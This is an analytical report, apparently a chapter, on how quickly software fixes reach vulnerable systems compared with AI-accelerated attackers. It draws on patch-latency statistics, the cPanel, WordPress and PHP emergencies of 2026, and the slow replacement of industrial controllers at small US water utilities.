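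As of October 2026, that lag was about half a year. On Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, the strongest open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't necessarily mean the lag has grown. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research.

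In AISI's tests on 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. The simulation had no active defenders, so this performance may not carry over to a well-guarded network. Cost was not a major barrier, as a long run cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, which performed worse.

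Single benchmarks can make the gap between open and closed models look smaller. According to Z.ai's own results, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), GLM-5.3 was better than Anthropic's Fable 5 at finding known flaws but remained behind at developing exploits. The gap also depends on when a developer tests, because closed models improved abruptly in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its July result could not be used to predict how soon open models would match that jump.

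The lag mattered less to the attackers in Anthropic's cases, because they were already using closed models, sometimes through stolen accounts. But Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. If the same is true of other developers' models, attackers can use mid-range closed models almost as soon as they are released, but will have to wait months for the equivalent of the best ones.

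### Which attackers and which defenders

Good figures on defensive adoption are harder to find than stories about attacks. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton concluded in 2026 that attackers had adopted AI faster than governments and companies had for defence. CyberScoop's *Attackers are exploiting AI faster than defenders can keep up* points out that the firm sells AI security tools, and the evidence the article describes consists mostly of incidents. Successful attacks can show that some attackers adopt AI quickly, but they don't measure how many defenders are slow to do so. Experts consulted by Axios expect defenders in general to see gains two to three years after attackers start automating, though some defenders are already well ahead of that forecast.

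Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to better models and the team's improvements in directing them, both within a few months. Google had used AI to catch a flaw in a widely used database program before its release. The AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. These organisations write their own software, employ specialists and can change their procedures without asking a supplier, so they can adopt AI roughly as fast as a state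 espionage group.

Most companies are customers of such firms and are in a worse position, because a business whose data sits with an online software provider depends on how quickly that provider acts, as roughly 200 customers did in the ShinyHunters case. Extortion groups have both the skill to use AI and an established way to profit from it, so they probably have the largest lead over their usual victims. A small firm can reduce the risk by choosing a better provider, but has little influence over how quickly that provider adopts AI for defence.

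Low-skilled criminals still use old scripts, and those scripts still work against trailing-edge organisations, which have not fixed old flaws. These criminals could adopt AI abruptly, because they mostly buy services from others and do not need to learn new techniques themselves. Hughes and colleagues describe one possibility as a "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box", an automated package that a single person could run. If a skilled group built one that worked, thousands of customers could start using AI by buying it.

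## How a software fix travels from discovery to installation

Old attack scripts keep working partly because many people must act before a software fix protects a machine. Someone reports a flaw, the software's maintainers correct it, other companies add the correction to products that reuse the code, and each customer installs it. The full route has ten stages, although many fixes skip some and automatic updates remove several of the later ones.

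| Stage | Who acts | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The person who found the flaw | No clear contact for security problems |
| Triage | The software's maintainers | Too many false or vague reports |
| Writing the patch | The maintainers | Few developers, risk of breaking something else |
| Release | The maintainers | Testing, bundling with other changes |
| Advisory | The maintainers or an agency such as CISA | Coordination, agreed periods of secrecy |
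| Inclusion in products | Companies that reuse the code | Not knowing which products contain it, safety tests |
| Customer testing | The customer's IT staff | Fear that the update will cause an outage |
| Maintenance slot | Managers of the affected service | Systems that have to run day and night |
| Installation | IT staff or the supplier's technicians | Missing inventories, manual work, unsupported versions |
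| Verification | Security staff | Scans that miss machines or copies of the code |

### From the report to the public warning

At triage, maintainers check whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is. AI has made this harder for some of them. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports after a flood of worthless AI-written ones. The share of reports they could confirm had fallen from above 15% to below 5%, according to the software engineer Abhinav Agarwal in *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery*. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* lists a second reward programme that closed because of its backlog.

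Careful use of AI can have the opposite effect. In 2026 Agarwal used AI-assisted review to find nine flaws in two unfamiliar open-source projects, each within a week. The reports included the exact lines of code and instructions for reproducing each problem. CISA coordinated both disclosures, and the maintainers of both projects began committing fixes within a day.

The maintainers of DCMTK, a toolkit that manufacturers build into medical imaging systems, received a report of flaws on 11 May, made the first fix on 12 May and finished on 29 May, according to the timeline in Agarwal's *OFFIS DCMTK* (2026). CISA published its advisory on 30 June, seven weeks after the first fix, and the project still had no numbered release containing the fixes. The official record for one of the flaws, MITRE's *CVE-2026-50254* (2026), pointed users to a snapshot of the code and recommended the next release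 "once it becomes available".

The other was libIEC61850, which carries control and protection messages inside electrical substations. Agarwal (2026), in *libIEC61850*, dates the report to 7 May and the fixes for all four flaws to the next day. The release and the advisory both came out on 23 July, 76 days after the fixes. The advisory was one of seven on industrial control systems that CISA (2026) published that day.

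In the meantime the corrected code was public, so anyone could compare it with the old version to look for the flaw, while hospitals and utilities had not been told they should act. Neither advisory reported any attacks. But in February 2025 the software company Ivanti released an update that, according to Agarwal, defenders saw as routine maintenance. Attackers probably studied it to find the flaw, and by mid-March, weeks before the advisory, they were breaking into customers' systems.

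When a fix has to become public before a release is ready, Agarwal proposes an interim advisory that names the component and the versions at risk. The advisory would also alert attackers who had missed the fix, so it is worth the risk only if operators can do something useful before the release, such as isolating the device.

Two cases chosen by the person who found the flaws can't establish a typical delay, but they are consistent with Lohn and Jackson's finding that writing patches faster would change little.

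### From the release to a protected machine

The second half of the route determines patch latency, the time from a fix's release to its installation on a given system. Users of much ordinary software get fixes within days through an established channel. A hospital has to wait for the manufacturer of its scanner to build the corrected library into a new version and test it for safety. A manufacturer with no record of which products contain the library may not know that it needs to start this work. Once the new version is ready, the hospital needs a maintenance slot and sometimes a visit from a technician. The hospital usually can't rebuild the scanner's software itself, so its realistic options are to press the manufacturer for the fix and to apply a compensating control, a measure that reduces risk while the flaw remains, such as isolating the device.

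Customers also have reasons to delay updates. An administrator who installs a faulty update gets the blame for the outage it causes, whereas waiting may never lead to an attack. Testing first is therefore sensible, particularly in a hospital or power station, but it adds days or weeks even when the update has no faults.

The delay varies greatly by type of machine. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, by Qualys, a company that sells vulnerability scanning and automated patching, examines 52 prominent flaws. On laptops and other endpoints, where companies already automate patching, the median time to fix flaws was consistently under 14 days. For one flaw in Cisco's network equipment, the median was 232 days. Staff have to arrange downtime for such equipment and often update it by hand.

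Two attacks in 2017 exploited failures at these later stages. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows on 14 March. On 12 May, 59 days later, the WannaCry worm began using the flaw to encrypt files and demand ransom, disrupting hospitals across England. Most of the infected hospital machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the fix was available but staff had not installed it. Microsoft had ended general support for Windows XP in 2014 and released a public fix for it only after the attack had begun.

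Equifax failed to install a fix in 2017 because it did not find all the software that needed it. The maintainers of Apache Struts, a framework for building web applications, published the fix on 7 March, and two days later Equifax's security team told staff to install it within 48 hours. Nobody installed it on the portal where consumers disputed their credit records. Equifax lacked the inventory that its own auditors had recommended, and a scan the following week missed the flaw on the portal. Attackers entered through the portal on 13 May, 67 days after the fix came out, and stayed until late July.

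### What Verizon's figures measure

The most cited recent figures on patching come from the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, which covers more than 13,000 organisations. All of them concern flaws on CISA's KEV list. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* gives the main results:

- Organisations fully fixed 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before.
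- The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32.
- The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch, up from 11.

Fully fixing a vulnerability is a demanding standard. Organisations had left only 16% entirely unfixed, up from 12%, according to Zafran's *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026). The 58% between fully fixed and entirely unfixed were presumably fixed on some machines but not others.

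The 26% is also far below a figure from Qualys, which supplied Verizon with patching data. Qualys reports that organisations had closed 91% of instances in the same period, where an instance is one flaw on one machine. Both figures can be right if Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when an organisation has dealt with every affected machine. If each machine independently had a 91% chance of being fixed, an organisation with 14 affected machines would have fixed all of them only 27% of the time.

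If organisations fully fixed only 26% of flaws, the median of 43 days to full patching must cover only those flaws, because there is no median across all flaws when more than half were never fully patched. It therefore doesn't measure the delay on the rest. Qualys' own median of 9 days also leaves out machines that were never fixed. It is shorter because it measures the time to fix a single machine, whereas most of the time to full patching is spent reaching the last machines.

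The rise from 11 to 16 is a rough measure of workload because it counts different flaws, each of which may affect one server or thousands of laptops. Verizon blames the worse results on the growing number of flaws, and Qualys' data support this, since the number of instances rose by 78% in a year while the median time to close them stayed the same. Part of that growth may come from customers scanning more of their machines, and Qualys has a commercial interest in concluding that human effort has reached its limit. Still, staff do not seem to have become slower at fixing any one machine.

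Organisations were falling behind before Mythos Preview and similar models began adding thousands of flaws to the queue, so AI-found flaws did not cause the decline. The data cover November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, and Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) states that they predate the latest frontier models.

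### The long tail

Qualys followed each instance from the day CISA listed the flaw, whether or not anyone fixed it. The last column of the table comes from the simple adoption curve introduced earlier, starting at 86% with a floor of 9% and a half-life of 18 days. This curve fits the first month of the 2024–25 data.

| Days after listing | Still open, 2023–24 | Still open, 2024–25 | Simple curve |
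|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 86% | 86% |
| 7 | 60% | 68% | 68% |
| 28 | 27% | 35% | 35% |
| 91 | 15% | 21% | 11% |
| 182 | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| 364 | 5% | 9% | 9% |

After three months, nearly twice as many instances were still open as the curve predicts. A single half-life can't describe both laptops that update within days and network equipment that takes most of a year. Joining the 2024–25 points with straight lines gives an average of about 70 days of exposure per instance in the first year, roughly three quarters of it after day 28. Over the final 84 days, the open share fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%, which left about 47 million instances open.

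The true tail is probably longer than in Qualys's data. Qualys acknowledges that it observed recently listed flaws for less than a full year, which makes the end of the curve look slightly better than it should. The data also come from organisations that pay for scanning, so they leave out many organisations that are slow to patch, as well as forgotten machines.

Kopriva (2025), in *How quickly do we patch?*, used 30 months of data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to track systems with flaws on CISA's list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). For most of these flaws, the number of vulnerable systems fell slowly and then levelled off. Kopriva traced the sharp drops to owners retiring old systems. In spring 2023, for example, the number of email servers exposed to three Microsoft Exchange flaws fell steeply just after Microsoft ended support for the 2013 version.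 Shodan could identify only 200 to 250 of the roughly 1,380 flaws on the list at the time of the study, and it sometimes misjudges whether a system has the fix, so the trends are more reliable than the exact counts.

End of support can reduce the number of systems that stay unpatched for a long time, by prompting owners to replace them. But owners who keep an unsupported system, often because it runs something they can't easily move, get no further fixes.

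Embedded copies are harder to deal with because the owner may not know they exist. Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record events, and Log4Shell is a severe flaw in it that became public in December 2021. In 2022, 40% of Log4j downloads were of vulnerable versions, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. By late 2024 the share had fallen to 13%. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that it was still about 13% in 2025, or some 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads.

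Those figures count downloads rather than exposed systems, and an automated process may download the same file many times. A closer measure of exposure is the share of running programs that contain the flaw. ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* cites monitoring by the company Contrast Security in late 2024, which found vulnerable versions in 12% of Java applications.

Developers still download vulnerable software when fixes are available. About 95% of downloads with vulnerable components had a safer version available, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025*. Developers choose a version once and never update it, or they use a component that relies on an old version of Log4j. The vulnerable share of downloads in 2025 was 29% in India and 9% in the United States, which suggests that development practices make a large difference.

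Attackers still use many old flaws. In Verizon's data, 48% of the flaws on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list were under almost continuous attack, and Zafran notes that four fifths of those dated from before 2024. The risk from a typical flaw may decline with age, but the flaws on this list are not typical, because CISA adds only those that attackers are known to have exploited.

### Whether choosing well matters more than speed

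Attackers ignore most flaws. By February 2026, CISA's list contained 1,517 of the 315,354 flaws published to date, or 0.5%. Qualys classes 357 of the 48,172 flaws published in 2025 as remotely exploitable, used by attackers and supported by working exploit code. VulnCheck's broader count for that year is equivalent to less than 2% of the number published. If an organisation could fix the few flaws that attackers will use within days of their discovery, it could leave the others for months at little risk, and its slow average speed would hardly matter.

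In Verizon's data, even the best organisations fix only 30% to 40% of instances of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first week after detection, a range that has barely moved in years. Tod Beardsley, a former section chief at CISA, concludes from this in runZero's *Beyond bugs* that organisations have to choose what to fix first, based on how dangerous each flaw is, where the affected machine sits and how easily an attacker can reach it. He also points out that 69% of breaches began with something other than a software flaw, such as phishing or a stolen password, and faster patching would not have prevented those.

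A company that patched every server facing the internet but left one isolated test machine unpatched would count as having failed, so the 26% is a poor measure of danger. However, the KEV list is already limited to priority flaws, and 16 a year leaves little need to prioritise further. Most organisations knew which flaws mattered but still did not fix them everywhere, because they had difficulty reaching all the machines.

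CISA adds a flaw to its list only after attackers have used it, so organisations that want to act sooner need a forecast. The best-known is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will try to use a flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that publishes EPSS, compared scores from October 2023 with the attacks of the following month. Fixing every flaw with a severity rating of at least 7 out of 10 would have required work on 57% of all published flaws and covered 82% of those that attackers used. Fixing only the flaws to which EPSS gave at least a 10% chance would have required work on 2.7% of published flaws and covered 63% of those that attackers used.

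That is about a twentieth of the work for three quarters of the benefit, which is strong evidence for prioritising. But it would have missed 37% of the flaws under attack, and an attacker may need only one. Nor can any ranking of published flaws help with those that attackers use first. Among Qualys' 52 prominent flaws, attackers had exploited 26 before disclosure and another three on the same day. (Qualys chose these flaws because it had complete records of the attacks, so they are probably worse than average.)

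In 2024–25 organisations patched 63.7 million instances of flaws before CISA listed them, 30% more than the year before, but the share of all instances patched this early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Qualys credits good prioritisation for these early fixes, but organisations that simply install every update each month would also make some of them.

AI may also make forecasts less reliable. EPSS is trained on past attacks, so if exploits become easier to develop, attackers may start using flaws with low scores before the scores adjust. Rapid7 already reports a sharp drop in the number of high-probability flaws that remain unexploited. A high score is therefore a stronger reason to act, but defenders have less time to do so.

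Prioritising fixes helps most where staff know what systems they have and can install the fixes themselves. A company can't prioritise a server it has lost track of, and a hospital that correctly decides to fix its scanner first still has to wait for the manufacturer.

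## What automatic updates change, shown by three emergencies in 2026

Many products, unlike a hospital scanner, install fixes by themselves. With automatic updates, the software looks for a fix and installs it unless the owner has switched this off. With a forced update, the maker also sends the fix to owners who never asked for automatic updates. Both kinds can remove customer testing, the wait for a maintenance slot and manual installation, but they don't shorten the earlier stages, from the report of a flaw to the release of its fix.

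Three emergencies in 2026 give some idea of how much automatic updates help. Each involved flaws that let attackers take over web servers without a password. cPanel is a control panel that hosting companies use to run servers that may each hold hundreds of customers' websites. WordPress is a widely used program for building websites. PHP is the programming language that WordPress and much of the rest of the web run on. The survey company W3Techs finds it on 69% of websites whose server-side language it can identify, according to David's *Check Your PHP Version* (2026).

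| | cPanel | WordPress ("wp2shell") | PHP ("PHP2Shell") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who delivered the fix | The maker | The WordPress project | Linux distributors, hosting companies, appliance makers and others |
| First recorded attack | 23 February | 17 July, about 90 minutes after the fix | 17 October |
| Fix | 28 April | 17 July | 21 October |
| Mass attacks or scanning | 1 May | Within days of the fix | Within two hours of the fix |
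| Reported coverage | Over 98% after about a week | About 82% after four weeks | About 0.13% after 12 hours |
| Known damage | Ransomware file names on 7,135 servers | Over 100 rogue administrator accounts on decoy servers | 24 firewalls, according to one report |

The coverage figures are for different lengths of time and kinds of system, so they are only a rough guide to which route worked best.

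### cPanel: the maker pushes the fix

cPanel confirmed its flaw on 27 April and published corrected versions the next afternoon, about 29 hours later by the timeline in cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* (2026). It used automated tools to update servers that had not yet changed over. It also wrote fixes for several versions that it had stopped supporting, and helped hosting companies whose servers were locked to one version and so rejected the update. About a week later it reported that over 98% of servers worldwide were running an updated version.

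Most software makers would not have updated the unsupported versions, and those servers would have stayed unprotected. By updating them, cPanel raised the adoption curve's coverage as well as shortening its half-life.

The chief executive of KnownHost, a hosting company, saw attempted attacks as early as 23 February, 64 days before the fix, according to webhosting.today (2026), though this is only one company's account. cPanel acknowledges that it received two reports during April and could not reproduce the first. Confirming the flaw sooner might have brought the fix forward, though probably not to February.

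If KnownHost is right, even a server updated a full week after the fix came out was exposed for 71 days, and for 64 of those days no fix existed. Those 64 days were probably much less dangerous than the last seven, because few attackers knew about the flaw then. The internet-scanning company Censys counted 146 cPanel servers behaving maliciously on 30 April and 15,448 on 1 May. It also found file names left by ransomware on 7,135 servers. That is 0.7% of the roughly 1.05 million cPanel servers it could see, but one server can hold many businesses' websites.

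The worst day therefore came three days after the release, and cPanel did not report what share of servers had the update by then. The 98% also includes servers that attackers had entered before the update, and installing a fix does not remove an intruder. Some hosting companies had taken cPanel offline on 28 April, which protected their customers whether or not the update had arrived.

### WordPress: 90 minutes to respond

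The WordPress project released its fix on Friday 17 July and forced the update through its automatic system. The security company Patchstack saw attacks about 90 minutes later, according to *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), an advisory from RSOC, a security centre at UT Austin. *wp2shell* (2026), an account by the hosting company Falcon Internet, dates the fix to 18 July and the first confirmed attacks to 20 July. The later attack date comes from another company's sensors, so both attack dates can be right if attackers needed a few days to reach most of the web.

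An administrator who waited until Monday morning had little chance of updating in time on either timetable. Firewall rules were a poor stopgap, because Patchstack found that attackers could bypass nearly every rule that security companies published in the first hours. Automatic updating was the only realistic way to protect most small sites in time.

The automatic update still missed many sites. Falcon Internet cites a dashboard run by the WordPress security company Defiant, which showed that about 18% of the affected sites Defiant evaluated were still unpatched in mid-August. Falcon Internet explains that an update can fail without warning because the site's file permissions block it or because the hosting company has switched automatic updates off. This explanation is plausible, though Falcon Internet sells managed updates and has a commercial interest in making it.

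The 18% may be low compared with what an older flaw would leave. This flaw did not affect sites left untouched for years, because it was only in versions from 6.8 onwards, and 6.8 came out in April 2025. Every affected site had therefore been installed or updated within the previous 15 months.

The damage is hard to measure. The security company watchTowr found more than 100 administrator accounts that attackers had created on its honeypots, decoy systems that researchers leave open to attack. These accounts prove that the attacks worked but give little indication of how many real sites were compromised. A centre that monitors US state and local governments also saw attacks on its members. As with cPanel, owners who updated late still had to check whether someone had already got in.

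### PHP: no single updater

Automatic updates could not have shortened the first delay in the PHP case. In 2024, a PHP developer fixing another problem noticed the first signs of one of the two flaws, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team suspected that attackers might be able to exploit it but found no concrete way to do so. Each possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many third-party add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, and it repeatedly stopped and restarted the work. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and also blames a lack of resources.

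AI-assisted research ended the uncertainty. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack with the same root cause, and OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day. David recounts that the security firm Wiz, using AI models from Google and OpenAI, confirmed an attack on WordPress and Drupal within two days of discovering a flaw. The maintainers needed another ten weeks to produce and coordinate the fix.

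PHP reaches servers through many suppliers, and WordPress's updater does not replace the copy of PHP that WordPress runs on. A site that updated WordPress automatically in July therefore still depended on its hosting company to update PHP in October. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the PHP maintainers sent patches to the biggest web hosts before the public release. This partly made up for the lack of a central updater, because each host could protect a great many sites before the patches became public.

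The flaws stayed secret until two days before the planned release date of 22 October. According to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, screenshots and a video then spread online, watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, and the PHP project released the fix a day early. Most of the leaked details were wrong, so administrators who acted on them could waste time on the wrong stopgap. The foundation also accuses the software supplier Chainguard of publishing corrected copies before the release, which gave attackers something to study while other users waited. Chainguard did not respond to questions about this, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

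According to Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026), Amazon's honeypots recorded an even earlier attempt to exploit the flaw, on 17 October. Nobody has established whether the attacker had obtained leaked details or found the flaw independently.

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how operators had to work out on release day whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had arrived. *Reputation Radar #17* cites a Qualys count showing that organisations had patched 199,000 of roughly 156 million installations, or about 0.13%, twelve hours after disclosure. The illustrative curve with a 30-day half-life and 80% coverage would give 0.9% by then, about seven times as many. However, scans can lag behind patching, and 12 hours is too soon to estimate how many systems will eventually get the fix.

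Many vulnerable PHP systems will probably never get a patch. The PHP project fixed versions 8.2 to 8.5 but offers no official fix for 8.1 or older, as Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes. Cran (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619* that about three quarters of the PHP services that disclose their version run 8.1 or older. Cisco's security researchers, whom Greig cites, estimate that roughly half of vulnerable systems may never get a patch.

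The lower estimate may be closer to the truth. Careful administrators often hide the version number, so the services that show it are probably worse maintained than average. Corrected source code also exists for PHP 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), and Linux distributors often fix an old version without changing its number. But someone still has to build or supply the corrected version. Old routers, storage devices and office appliances also contain PHP, often without their owners knowing. The security analyst Sanabria considers those devices low risk as long as untrusted networks cannot reach them.

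### Why mass break-ins had not followed by late October

*PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, saw hundreds of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws within two hours of the announcement and millions by the next day. Yet the vice-president of the BSI, Germany's cyber agency, had seen no attempt succeed and said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster. On 26 October, when CISA listed the flaws and gave federal agencies three days to fix them, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* still found no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation.

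The main reason was that the flaws were hard to exploit, and the honeypots are the best evidence for this. By 28 October, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had recorded more than 209,000 attempts and two successes, both from one address. Not all of its sensors were vulnerable, so this isn't a true success rate. A researcher at Perplexity recorded 35 successes, but on a server he had set up to favour the attacker. Nobody was trying to protect these decoys, so good defence cannot explain why attacks on them so rarely worked. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) found no public exploit that was reliable on a default PHP setup, and the number of new attacking addresses held steady at about 130 a day.

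Restraint by researchers also helped. A team at the start-up Tolmo built a working exploit in less than a day. The security firm Trail of Bits built one too, which its chief executive said worked on standard setups under normal load, but the firm did not release it. If a criminal group had built one first, the same slow patching could have led to a disaster, so Whittaker is right to count luck among the explanations.

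Emergency measures protected some sites that did not yet have the fix. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, and companies and governments elsewhere closed hundreds of websites. CrowdSec had a filter ready nearly four hours before the official fix. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. Closing a site for a day was reasonable when nobody knew how reliable the attacks were, but a bank can't do it every month, and AI-assisted research may make such emergencies much more frequent.

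The absence of reports was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because victims may take weeks to discover a break-in. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries and entered a network linked to the US government. The report should be treated with caution, because the security company Palo Alto Networks had just withdrawn its claim that attackers had used the flaws to attack a European agency. If the report is correct, the attackers chose firewall appliances, which website updates do not reach.

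### The risk of updating everyone at once

These cases weaken the objection to resilience that assumes each institution has to adopt defences through its own budgets and approvals. A small firm whose website is hosted on a cPanel server got the fix without making any decision. But the cases differ in too many other ways to show exactly how much the updater contributed. For example, the PHP flaws dated back to version 5.4, released in 2012, so they affected abandoned systems that would have been hard to update by any method.

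A central updater can also spread a mistake. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its protection software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of the program, but that setting did not apply to this kind of file.

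The usual remedy is to update a small group first and watch for trouble, as CrowdStrike has done since the outage. When the fix is public, this delay gives attackers time to exploit systems that haven't been updated. If WordPress had updated 1% of sites and waited six hours, the other 99% would have spent four and a half of those hours unpatched and under attack. A short trial is still worthwhile if a bad update could stop essential services, and testing in private before release avoids part of the trade-off between safety and speed.

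How to weigh these risks depends on the system. A blog's owner should normally accept every update at once, because repairing a crashed blog can wait until morning. An operator whose computers control pumps or generators may have more to fear from a faulty update than from a few more days of exposure to attack, and so has good reason to refuse automatic updates altogether.

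## Industrial equipment that lasts for decades, and the small utilities that run it

An operator who refuses automatic updates has to protect the equipment another way, often for decades. An industrial control system is operational technology that runs a physical process. Its basic component is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches machinery on and off according to a stored program. At a waterworks, a PLC might start a pump when the water in a tank drops below two metres and stop it when the water reaches five. Staff watch the readings on a screen and step in when something looks wrong.

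Industrial controllers often stay in service for 15 to 30 years. Their task barely changes in that time, so a utility gains little from a faster one. Replacing a controller also means stopping the process, rewiring the panel and testing everything again.

### How slowly replacement spreads protection

Suppose every buyer of a controller chooses a newly released secure model from today. If controllers last 20 years and owners replace them at a steady 5% a year, the secure model will make up a quarter of installed controllers after five years and half after ten. Its share after five years would be a third if controllers lasted 15 years, and a sixth if they lasted 30. The ten years needed to replace half of the older controllers is about 120 times the one-month half-life that Cyentia found for software flaws.

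For half of their controllers to be secure within five years, owners would have to replace 10% a year, double the usual number, and scrap equipment that still works. Adoption could easily be slower. If half of buyers stay with the old model because it is cheaper or matches their spare parts, only 12.5% of controllers will be secure after five years, and the old models they bought will run for another 20 years.

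A secure controller also needs maintenance, which its maker may stop providing. In a commentary for POWER, Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, expects many companies to focus on securing current versions of their software and stop supporting older ones, because developers' time is limited. AI-assisted defence could then protect new equipment sooner while leaving more old equipment unprotected.

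### Why operators can't simply patch

Installing a fix on a controller often means stopping the equipment it controls. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that some water utilities could not update their older systems without extended outages. Some utilities therefore keep using technology that its manufacturer no longer supports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector* (2025).

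Certification is also an obstacle, because a manufacturer may have approved only one combination of hardware and software, and an owner who installs a patch loses that approval. *Cybersecurity's Bottleneck*, an opinion piece by a security architect who used to work in manufacturing, mentions this problem, and also controllers that will never get an official patch because their makers have gone out of business. Even when a patch exists, engineers have to check that the plant still behaves safely with it. Smart Industry's *‘Legacy’ cyber risk* notes that operators usually reserve this testing for projects that add new functions. Some devices have no practical way to receive new software.

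Other weaknesses are part of the design. Modbus, a communication protocol from 1979 that is still common in industry, has no built-in way to check who sent a command. Adding such a check means changing every device that communicates with a controller, including the old ones. For reasons like these, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues), the US standards agency's main guidance on the subject, advises operators to weigh patching against uptime and safety and to rely on several layers of protection.

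AI tools that find flaws don't remove any of these obstacles. *Cybersecurity's Bottleneck* argues that for an operator who can't patch, these tools produce little more than a longer list of known weaknesses.

### Fifty thousand water utilities

The United States has about 49,500 community water systems, which supply the same homes all year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), 81% of them serve 3,300 people or fewer. That is about 40,000 systems, averaging roughly 600 people each, and together they supply 7% of the people on community systems. Fewer than 10% of systems serve 10,000 people or more, but they supply 84% of those people.

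Protecting about 4,500 larger utilities would therefore cover most of the population, but it would leave about 45,000 smaller ones exposed to an attacker who wants publicity or public alarm more than maximum damage.

Small utilities have very few staff. Chelsie Johnson, the superintendent of public works in Wilder, Idaho, told Cybersecurity Dive that two or three people have to run the whole town of 1,500. Money is also short, partly because utilities are reluctant to raise water rates, as GAO found.

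Many of the failures that officials report are basic. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees the sector, found utilities that had never changed default passwords, shared one login among all staff or let former employees keep their access. In 2024 it said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements to assess risks and plan for emergencies. That figure covers only inspected systems, and a utility can break a planning rule without being easy to attack.

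The agency's inspector general examined security more directly at 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people, and found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them (9%). Those 97 systems serve about 26.6 million people in total. Larger utilities tend to be better protected, but some of the largest also have serious weaknesses.

### EPA's attempt to require security checks

Federal law requires fairly little of these utilities. Systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including risks to their computers, write emergency response plans, and certify to EPA every five years that they have done both. All of this is voluntary for smaller systems.

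In March 2023 EPA issued a memorandum that interpreted existing rules as requiring states to check the security of operational technology during the water system inspections they already conduct about every three years. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, arguing that this was a new rule and that EPA had skipped the required public notice (NACWA, *EPA withdraws drinking water cybersecurity memo*, 2023). Two utility associations, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association (NRWA), joined the challenge, calling the inspections the wrong tool and warning of costly consequences for small systems (AWWA and NRWA, 2023).

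A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and EPA withdrew it on 11 October. In *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, Fox (2023) asked states to carry out the checks voluntarily and offered them technical help.

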